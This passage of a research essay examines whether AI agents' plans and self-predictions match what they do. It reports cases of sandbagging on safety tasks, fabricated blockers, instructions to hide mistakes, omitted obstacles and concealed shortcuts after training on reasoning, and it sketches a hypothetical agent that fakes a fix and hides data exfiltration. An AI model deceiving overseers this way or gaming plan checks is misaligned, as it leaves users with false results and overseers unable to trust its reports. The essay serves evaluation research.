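| **Given the model's measured rates in other conditions** | |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked about the model | 0.28 |
| **Given the exact test items** | |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves (average) | 0.35 |
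| **Given no questions to answer** | |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. The best predictor never consulted the model at all.

The figure of 0.35 slightly overstates how well the other models predict the agent, because an average of many answers contains less random error than a single answer. A fairer comparison matches one model's answers with one model's behaviour. In that comparison, answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The self-advantage was only 0.02, and it was similar for the question about AI agents in general.

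Models can't have a self-advantage where they all behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know. If *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the noise ceiling, the share of predictable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

This share was only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for breaches of company policy by airline agents. Those agents differed greatly from one another, but their self-predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with their behaviour.

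That result is much weaker evidence against agents' self-knowledge than it would be if the models had predicted steps and known what they would face. They predicted rates from the opening state alone, and the airline test had just seven conditions per model. The evidence is therefore weakest in the cases where agents have the most to know about themselves.

When the models had seen the exact items, their self-predictions still had a small partial correlation with their behaviour (0.12) after the researchers controlled for what other models did. This could be self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items in a way that the average of the other models did not capture.

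Another test shows why similarity is hard to rule out. The researchers showed models exact questions from the knowledge test and asked them to predict a named model's scores. The predictions correlated at 0.21 with the named model's scores but at 0.28 with the predicting model's own scores. Models apparently base their predictions about another model partly on how they would do themselves.

### A flattering self-description

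The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more favorable prediction. On the six evaluations where a high rate was bad, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate was good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing their results, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

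Asking a model about agents in general can give a less accurate answer than asking it about itself. In a test of whether models would pick a wrong answer to earn more points, their descriptions of themselves were too low by 2 percentage points on average, while their descriptions of agents in general were too high by 31.

The two questions also seem to produce different kinds of answers. In a separate check on six models, changing only the subject of the final question reduced the share of answers that were exactly zero from 72% to 49%. Both versions asked for a number out of 100, but the models often treated the question about themselves as a request for their policy. An agent might similarly say that it always runs the full test suite because a good programmer should. A researcher who finds that an agent overstates its testing should check whether it also overstates how much other agents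 test.

Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own behavior. When models saw only a description, the correlations were 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

### Training can move the target

Blandfort and Pawar trained each model on records of how often it answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then measured how much more often the model affirmed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no", and asked the model to predict this difference. After the training, the behaviour shifted along with the predictions.

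Before training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.76. Afterwards, they correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Scoring the model only against its old records would have exaggerated what it knew about itself. (For Llama 3.3 70B, the paper's table shows a better match with the new behaviour than with the old, 0.93 against 0.74, although the text says that this model partly describes its former self.)

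They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on Llama 3.3 70B. The model's accuracy in predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates of behaviour hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. This helps to reconcile the two papers, because predicting a single response and reporting general tendencies accurately seem to be different abilities.

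A plan, like a prediction of a single response, concerns one concrete task, but its steps come from a long series of decisions. Success on short answers therefore gives some reason to expect an agent to predict its own first step better than another model would, but much less reason to expect the same for its tenth.

### Predicting an agent's next tool call

*Speculate While You Reason* gives the closest published comparison for predicting steps. Each time the agent, Qwen3-4B, was about to call a tool, the researchers gave a predictor everything the agent had seen so far and asked it for the next call. A prediction counted as correct only if the tool and all the arguments matched exactly. The table shows how often three models of different sizes were correct before any special training.

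| Predictor | Search questions | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, predicting itself | 25.3% | 37.2% |

The predictors had the same information, so half of the second premise holds. But both outsiders were smaller than the agent, and accuracy rose steadily with size, so a different model with four billion parameters might have done as well as Qwen3-4B. The paper also tested Qwen3.5-4B as an agent and found the same pattern. Having the two 4B models predict each other would have been a much better test of self-advantage, but the paper did not do this.

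Even with the whole run so far in view, the agent predicted its next search exactly only a quarter of the time. Exact matching is strict, since a search with one word changed counts as a miss, but predicting a whole plan should be harder than predicting the next search.

### A plan written by an outsider

In *Willful Disobedience*, a tool called AgentPex has a separate model, GPT-5 mini, read the customer's request, the agent's instructions and the list of tools, then write the sequence of tool calls the request should require. A model judge compares this plan with the agent's trace and gives a score from 0 to 100.

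In one trace, a customer with seven flight reservations wanted to cancel the duplicates. The predicted plan was to look up the customer and all seven reservations, cancel the two that conflicted, look everything up again to confirm the cancellations, and calculate the refund. The agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cancelled the right reservations but did not look them up again.

AgentPex counts the missing check as the agent's mistake because the predicted plan describes what the agent should do. If the plan were scored as a prediction of what the agent would do, the mistake would be GPT-5 mini's. If the agent had left the check out of its own plan, it would have predicted this step better than GPT-5 mini did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped such checks 30 times in the traces studied, so skipping them could be a habit that an agent might know about but an outsider might miss.

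Across 424 traces, the average scores against the predicted plans were 81.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 80.1 for GPT-4.1 and 77.0 for o4-mini. The plans fitted all three agents about equally well, which suggests that the task determines much of what an agent does in customer service. But the scores are a judge's ratings, not shares of correct steps, and nobody asked the agents for their own plans.

The method would also need to change to provide a fair outsider. GPT-5 mini may consult the conversation to fill in concrete details of the plan, so it has access to events from the run. In a plan test, the outsider would have to write its plan before the run, from exactly the material the agent had when it wrote its own.

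### A grid of agents and predictors

For plans, the best design is probably a grid in which several agents each predict every agent's steps, including their own. Suppose agents A and B repair the same 40 bugs. Before the runs, each agent answers a fixed set of questions about its own steps and the other agent's. The table gives invented figures for the skill of these forecasts relative to predicting the usual routine.

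| Predictor | A's runs | B's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In such a grid, A predicts itself much better than it predicts B, and B predicts A better than it predicts itself. Both results could arise simply because A's runs are more regular, so they don't establish that A has self-knowledge or that B lacks it.

Suppose each score is the sum of a general level, the predictor's ability, the predictability of the agent's runs, and a bonus *s* when an agent predicts itself. Add the two scores for self-prediction and subtract the other two. Each predictor's ability and each agent's predictability then appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

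2*s* = (0.50 + 0.36) − (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.16.

The self-advantage is therefore 0.08. Subtracting it from the two self-prediction scores leaves 0.42 and 0.28, so A's runs are 0.12 easier to predict than B's, and A is the better predictor by 0.02. The same calculation for Llama and GPT-4o gives a self-advantage of about 15 percentage points. Resampling whole bugs gives a confidence interval for *s*.

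This calculation corrects for differences in general ability but not for unequal information, so both predictors need the same task description, the same list of tools and files, and the same opportunity to reason before answering. If one forecast is an average over ten copies of a model, the other should be as well. As in the withheld arm, neither agent should see any of the plans while it works.

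An outside model that has never seen agent A's earlier traces has no information about A's habits, so it makes sense to test outside models both with and without some of those traces. The traces may help an outside model at least as much as they help A. When Blandfort and Pawar gave six models one another's records, a model's predictions from its own record correlated with its behaviour at 0.24, and its predictions from another model's record correlated with that model's behaviour at 0.25.

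The grid should also include a row in which A answers the same questions about "a capable coding agent". If those answers predict A's runs as well as A's answers about itself do, A's plan may describe agents in general. Some tasks should call for an unusual procedure, since every predictor will do well on tasks that call for the usual one.

### Separating similarity from private knowledge

The self-advantage of 0.08 could still come from similarity. Suppose two runs by the same agent give the same answer to 90% of the questions, while runs by A and B agree on 70%. Suppose also that, in a larger grid of different agents, a predictor's skill rises by 0.04 for every 10 points of agreement between its own runs and the other agent's. The 20-point difference in agreement would then account for the entire 0.08.

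A more direct check adds a near-twin of A, such as the same model trained from a different random start or a version of A from slightly earlier in training. The researcher first confirms that the twin takes nearly the same steps as A. If the twin then predicts A's runs with a skill of 0.49, at most 0.01 of A's 0.50 could come from something only A has. Developers could run this check fairly easily on their own models, but outside researchers would mostly have to use open models.

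The acting agent never sees the plan, so it shares no memory of the plan with the copy that wrote it. Any advantage that copy has over the twin in predicting the agent must therefore come from the details of the trained model.

This last distinction matters for the stronger claim that the agent is reporting on its own internal states, but not for many practical purposes. A user who wants to know which file the agent will edit can use an accurate forecast whether it comes from private knowledge or from the agent's similarity to itself.

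### A tie does not make the plan false

Suppose agents A and B both give an 80% chance that A will make the repair in `locale_table.json`, and A does so in 80% of its runs. A's self-advantage is zero, even though its forecast is exactly right. Both agents may have inferred the 80% figure from the mention of French month names.

The two predictors can also tie after reaching their answers in different ways. A commuter and her colleague may both correctly predict that she will take the 8:15 train, she because she has decided to and he because she always takes it. His success doesn't show that she lacks an intention, but it does make her correct prediction poor evidence of one.

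If A and an outsider predict equally well, their level of skill matters as much as the tie. If both have a skill of 0.50, the plan contains information about the task. If both have a skill of zero, neither has predicted anything beyond routine. If both are close to the noise ceiling, the agent had little room to do better, whatever it knew.

Some ties occur only because there is too little data. If the standard error of the self-advantage is 0.05, an estimate of zero is compatible with a true advantage of nearly 0.10. It helps to look separately at the questions where the predictors disagree, because the others can't distinguish them. Suppose A and the outsider give opposite yes-or-no answers to 30 questions about A's runs, and A is right 18 times. Even if the 30 answers were independent, random guessing would get at least 18 right 18% of the time.

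These disagreements also help a user decide whether to approve a plan. If a second model reads the same task and expects the repair in `parser.py`, the user has a reason to ask the agent, before the run begins, why it chose the locale table.

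## What a low score can mean

Suppose the date-parsing agent keeps only three of its six commitments. A second grader has confirmed the misses, and the same three commitments fail in nearly all of 20 further runs, so neither a grading error nor random variation explains the score. The agent may have misunderstood how it works (poor self-modelling), changed its plan for a good reason (legitimate replanning), or meant to do something other than what it wrote (concealed intent).

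The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. In three invented runs, none of the agents runs the failing test first (C3), makes the repair in the locale table (C4) or runs the full suite at the end (C6).

One agent finds wrong month names in the locale table, works around them in `parser.py` and never runs a test. Nothing unexpected happens during the task. The agent handles most bugs this way but doesn't predict that it will.

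Another agent tries to run the failing test and finds that the test runner is missing. It then opens the locale table and sees that the month names are correct. It fixes `parser.py`, checks the fix with a short script, and tells the user that it couldn't run the tests.

The last agent never intended to fix the bug. It reads the expected date in the test file, makes `parser.py` return that date, and reports that it has fixed the bug.

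The traces differ in ways that the score ignores.

| | Poor self-modelling | Legitimate replanning | Concealed intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the misses fall? | Wherever the agent's habits differ from its description of them, often from the first steps | On steps that depend on the surprise | On steps that would get in the way of the hidden aim or expose it |
| Do they follow a surprising result? | No | Yes | Not usually, though the agent may claim that they do |
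| Do they recur? | Yes, on most similar tasks | Only when the surprise does | When the agent has the same opportunity and motive |
| Do consequential steps go unmentioned? | Sometimes in the plan, but the final report usually includes them | The original plan omits them, but the agent discloses them later | Yes, in both the plan and the final report |

Several of these can also occur in one run. An agent might replan for a good reason and then use the confusion to skip a check it never intended to make.

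### When a change of plan is legitimate

Plans are supposed to be open to revision, so a departure isn't a fault in itself. A grader can call it legitimate replanning if it passes three tests:

- **New information.** Before the departure, the trace contains a result that the agent didn't have when it planned and that conflicts with something the plan relied on.
- **Relevant response.** The agent changes the steps that the new information affects, in a way that addresses it.
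- **Disclosure.** The agent tells the user what it changed and why.

The grader should look for the new information in the tool results, not in the agent's account of them. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's alignment researchers, who noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported blockers that did not exist or that it had caused itself. A blocker that the agent caused can produce a real error message, so the grader also has to check whether one of the agent's earlier calls caused the blocker.

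Old information is a borderline case. *Ego2World* (2026), which turns cooking videos into simulated kitchens, has an agent that replans when an action fails. It also replans when a certain number of steps have passed since it last saw an object it needs, and then it looks again before proceeding. This rule seems sensible for coding agents too. The possibility that a file has changed since the agent read it justifies reading it again, but only what the agent then finds can justify dropping a step.

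### How much of a plan can one surprise excuse?

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models a plan as a graph that links each step to the steps that rely on its effects. When a step breaks, the agent has to reconsider that step and every step that depends on it, directly or indirectly, but can keep the rest of the plan. A missing test runner breaks C3 and C6, but it gives the agent no reason to make the repair in a different file. If the missing runner is the only surprise in the trace, the miss on C4 still needs an explanation.

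The model also gives the average number of steps that one broken step calls into question, if every step is equally likely to break:

1 + *R*/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on another, directly or indirectly. The date-parsing plan has five steps, excluding C5, the promise not to touch test files. If opening `parser.py` and repairing the locale table both depend on the search, and the final test run depends on the repair and therefore also on the search, there are four such pairs. One broken step then puts 1 + 4/5 = 1.8 steps in doubt on average. The figure would be 1 if the steps were independent and 3 if they formed a single chain.

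The relevance test therefore excuses few missed predictions when a plan's steps are independent, but in a chain of dependent steps, one early surprise can excuse almost every later miss. Tewari treats these figures as a worst case because an agent can replace the broken step and leave the later ones intact. For example, if the agent finds another way to run the tests, the surprise doesn't excuse missing C6.

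Agents may also change more of a plan than they need to. Tewari cites an older experiment with conventional planning software in which repairing a plan changed 8.9% of its first-step actions, while planning again from scratch changed 66.0%. A language model can write a new plan with very little computation, so it may well start again after a small surprise and abandon commitments that the surprise didn't affect. A user who relied on the old plan can fairly complain about these avoidable misses, but they are poor evidence that the agent was hiding something.

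The opposite failure is to receive new information and not respond to it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. The model learns of a constraint only by proposing a plan that violates it, and then has to propose another plan. For example, a model asked how to get the wrinkles out of a suit might propose ironing it, then learn that there is no iron in the house or that the user worries about very hot tools.

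The ten models often broke constraints they had already been told about. Each task averaged 0.3 repeated violations of constraints about the home and 0.5 of constraints about the user's preferences. About 18% of tasks ended early because the model's plans violated only known constraints for two turns in a row. The models proposed the forbidden steps openly to the person who had just ruled them out, so this is evidently not concealment.

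A response can also be relevant but poor. Gemini 3 Flash ended with a plan that satisfied every constraint on 90% of tasks, but only 43% of its final plans also passed a quality check, which included whether the plan would work and was safe. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, passed both on only 68% of tasks, though newer models may do better. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) also judges revised plans by their similarity to human-written ones and by task success. These measure planning ability well, but a grader deciding whether a departure was legitimate shouldn't require the new plan to succeed.

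*AdaPlanBench* tests plans on paper, so its results also leave open whether the models would have carried out their revised plans.

Disclosing changes to a plan matters because other people may be relying on the old one. Tewari's model penalizes every changed step for this reason. If the user can easily undo a step, the agent probably only needs to mention the change in its final report. If the step has lasting effects, such as deleting files or sending a message, the agent should disclose the change beforehand, because the user approved something else.

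A departure can fail one of the three tests for innocent reasons. If the trace contains no new information, the simplest explanation is usually poor self-modelling. If the agent had a good reason for the change but didn't report it, it may write bad reports.

### Original, revised and conditional plans

When an agent replans, its score depends heavily on which version of the plan the grader uses. Suppose the agent that found the test runner missing and the month names correct then wrote a revised plan to make the repair in `parser.py`, check it with a script, leave the test files alone, and tell the user that the tests hadn't run. Its original plan had also contained three conditional commitments: to use a script if the test runner didn't work, to look for the fault in the parser if the month names were correct, and to consult the user if the fix would change how English dates are read. The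 last condition never arose.

| Scored against | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3 hits out of 6 | How well the user could foresee the run when approving it |
| Conditional commitments | 2 hits out of 2, and 1 void | How well the agent foresaw its response to surprises |
| Revised plan | 4 hits out of 4 | How well the agent knew its next steps after both surprises |

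All three results are correct, and a researcher should report them separately because an average would hide that half of the plan the user approved did not come true.

The score for the revised plan is the easiest to inflate. An agent that revised its plan before every call could score 100% and still tell the user nothing useful in advance. Researchers should therefore report how often the agent revised its plan and how many calls in advance it made each new commitment.

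The null model also needs the information the agent had when it wrote the revision. Once an agent knows that the month names are correct, the parser is the obvious place to look. If 95% of comparable runs repair the parser after the same discovery, correctly predicting that repair carries only 0.07 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for a hit on C4 in the original plan.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* gives credit for replanning by checking an agent's actions against each planned "(or replanned)" step, while a separate judge checks whether the new plan deals with whatever triggered the change. This makes sense for finding faults in an agent's work, but it is too generous for a test of foresight, because the agent would lose no points for surprises that a better plan could have anticipated.

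Conditional commitments are probably the fairest way to score an agent that expects to adapt. The agent gets credit for knowing what it will do in circumstances it can't yet see, and the grader can still record the commitments before the run. However, they cover only the situations the agent anticipated.

### Running the task again without the surprise

A surprise in the trace may not have caused the departure. For example, if the test runner is missing, an agent that never runs tests would have skipped them anyway. A researcher can check by removing the surprise and running the task again.

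The researcher installs the test runner, changes nothing else, and keeps the original plan and grading rules. If the acting agent could see its plan the first time, it should see the same plan again. Each version needs repeated runs. Suppose the agent ran the failing test before its first edit in none of 20 runs without the runner. With the runner installed, the result could go several ways:

- In 18 of 20 runs, the agent runs the test first. The missing runner explains the misses.
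- In 2 of 20 runs, it does so. The agent would have skipped the test anyway, and the missing runner was at most an excuse.
- In 11 of 20 runs, it does so. The surprise seems to explain some of the misses, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%.

The researcher has to change the repository itself, because deleting the error message from the agent's history would leave the runner missing, and the agent would soon get the same error. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) takes its title from this kind of mismatch. Starting from a clean copy also helps identify blockers the agent causes. If the runner works at the start of every run and keeps breaking partway through, the agent's calls are probably the cause.

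Some surprises are hard to remove without changing the task. To make the agent's assumption about the month names true, the researcher would have to move the fault into the locale table, which makes it a different bug. A sensible control is a separate version of the task with the fault moved to another part of `parser.py`. If the agent keeps C4 only when the fault is in the table, its behaviour changed because of the fault's location there, not just because it had a new bug to fix.

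Rerunning the task without the surprise can show whether a low score came from legitimate replanning. It can't distinguish the other two explanations, that the agent misunderstands its own habits or that it hides its aim, because in both cases the agent will keep missing the same commitments.

### Poor self-modelling or concealment?

Errors that make an agent look better than it is, such as promising tests it never runs, are not enough to show deception. We would expect such errors from deception, but Blandfort and Pawar found that models also describe themselves too favourably when they have no apparent reason to deceive. The plan's wording is unlikely to settle the matter either, because wording is a poor guide to whether people are lying about what they intend to do.

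A more useful test varies what the agent could gain by hiding something. An agent that is mistaken about its own habits should make similar errors whoever reads the plan and whatever the work is for, whereas concealment should depend on the motive. After noticing the false blockers, OpenAI used a related design in which it gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes, the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

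A plan test could ask for a plan under each framing. If both plans described the same work but the agent then did less of it on the safety tasks, its plan for those tasks would have left out something important. But the agent might not know that the framing affects it. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. In most of the sessions that first caught the researchers' attention, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

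In the withheld arm, the copy that writes the plan could conceal a step only by foreseeing it and deliberately leaving it out. A miss there therefore suggests poor self-modelling more strongly than the same miss would if the agent could see its own plan.

The best evidence of concealment is a record of the agent deciding to conceal, because no hit rate can establish intent. In September 2026 OpenAI published examples from the summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol had written during training so that it could continue tasks too long for its context window. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, describes two of them. In one, the agent couldn't find some historical data, so it proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. In the other, the agent noticed that its sources didn't match their labels and instructed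 its continuation not to mention this.

### How much a low score raises the probability of concealment

Suppose that 1% of agents conceal something, and that low plan scores occur in 50% of concealing cases, compared with 30% of others. These numbers are invented. Among 10,000 agents, the results would be as follows.

| | Low score | Higher score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals | 50 | 50 | 100 |
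| Does not conceal | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,020 | 6,980 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 3,020 agents with low scores, or about 1.7%, conceal anything. The low score has raised the probability of concealment from 1% to 1.7%, and someone who accused every agent with a low score would be wrong about more than 98% of them.

One agent's scores are not independent, so repeated low scores are weaker evidence of concealment than they may seem. If the scores were independent, each low one would multiply the odds of concealment by 50/30, and nine would bring the probability to about 50%. But if the 30% are mostly agents that always describe themselves badly, they will score low every time, and the ninth low score will add almost nothing to the first.

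The actual rate of concealment is unknown. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. These are shares of summaries rather than agents, and one agent can write many summaries. They also exclude any concealment that an agent doesn't write down. If the same percentages of agents were concealing something, a low score would raise the probability that an agent is doing so from 2.15% to 3.5% for Sol and from 0.27% to 0.4% for Astra.

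The 50% figure is just as uncertain, and the true value may even be below 30%, because an agent that conceals skilfully has good reason to keep the commitments that a grader can check. If only 10% of concealing agents got low scores, a low score would reduce the probability of concealment from 1% to about 0.3%.

More specific evidence can raise the probability of concealment much more. Suppose a grader finds a step with lasting effects that the plan didn't mention, that no new information prompted, and that the final report also left out. If this happens in 20% of concealing cases and 0.5% of others, finding it raises the probability of concealment from 1% to about 29%. That is a good reason to read the whole trace and stop the agent from doing similar work unsupervised, though it isn't proof.

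### A perfect score with something left out

A high score is not much reassurance either. In the table of 10,000 agents, 50 of the 6,980 with higher scores conceal something, so a higher score reduces the probability of concealment only from 1% to 0.7%.

An agent can keep all six commitments in the date-parsing plan and also copy the repository to an outside server. A matching program that ignores extra actions, like the one Oota and colleagues used, would pass such a run. Detecting the copying would require a separate count of unmentioned actions with lasting effects.

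Hidden purposes are harder to catch because they don't have to add any steps. An agent that promises to search the repository before editing satisfies C2 whether it is looking only for the date code or also hoping to find a password. Its search terms might reveal the hidden purpose, but a broad search could serve both. The plan would then describe the agent's actions accurately while misleading readers about the reason for them.

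An agent can also leave out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had apparently noticed them.

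In a plan test, such an agent could say that it will read the sales data, calculate the totals and write a summary. If one month's data file were missing, it could still do all three with the files it had. The plan would get three hits out of three, but the user would receive totals that left out that month, with no warning.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that many of them reflect reporting habits rather than a settled aim to deceive, since an agent determined to hide an obstacle would have less reason to obey an instruction to reveal it. Omissions of either kind do the user the same harm, and a plan score would not detect them.

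OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### What happens if developers train on plan scores

Rewarding agents for accurate plans could teach them to predict their steps better or to stick to the plans they gave. It could also teach them to leave out anything that might lower their score.

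A training accident at Google gives some reason to worry about this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly connected to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

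OpenAI has a similar explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report, the company thinks misleading answers earned higher rewards during training, which encouraged the model to carry misleading strategies from one summary to the next.

Neither case proves that training on plan scores would have the same effect. A plan is a statement to the user, whereas the reasoning in Google's case was the model's working. In Google's run, the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut, but a plan score can penalise an agent for omitting a consequential step because it compares the plan with an independent trace.

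A score that counts only hits and misses would lack this protection. If the grader marks down an agent for writing "I may have to special-case this date" but doesn't penalise one that special-cases the date without saying so, training will favour leaving such steps out of the plan. Penalising unmentioned steps should help, but only for the kinds of steps the grader can recognise. An agent could still learn to get the same result through a tool or command that the grading rules don't cover.

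The cautious choice is to use plan scores only for measurement, not training. A developer who does train on them can check for the problem by having people read the agent's full traces, before and after training, on a separate set of tasks that offer tempting shortcuts. If plan scores and the number of unmentioned shortcuts both rise, the agent has learned to write safer plans without becoming more open about what it does.
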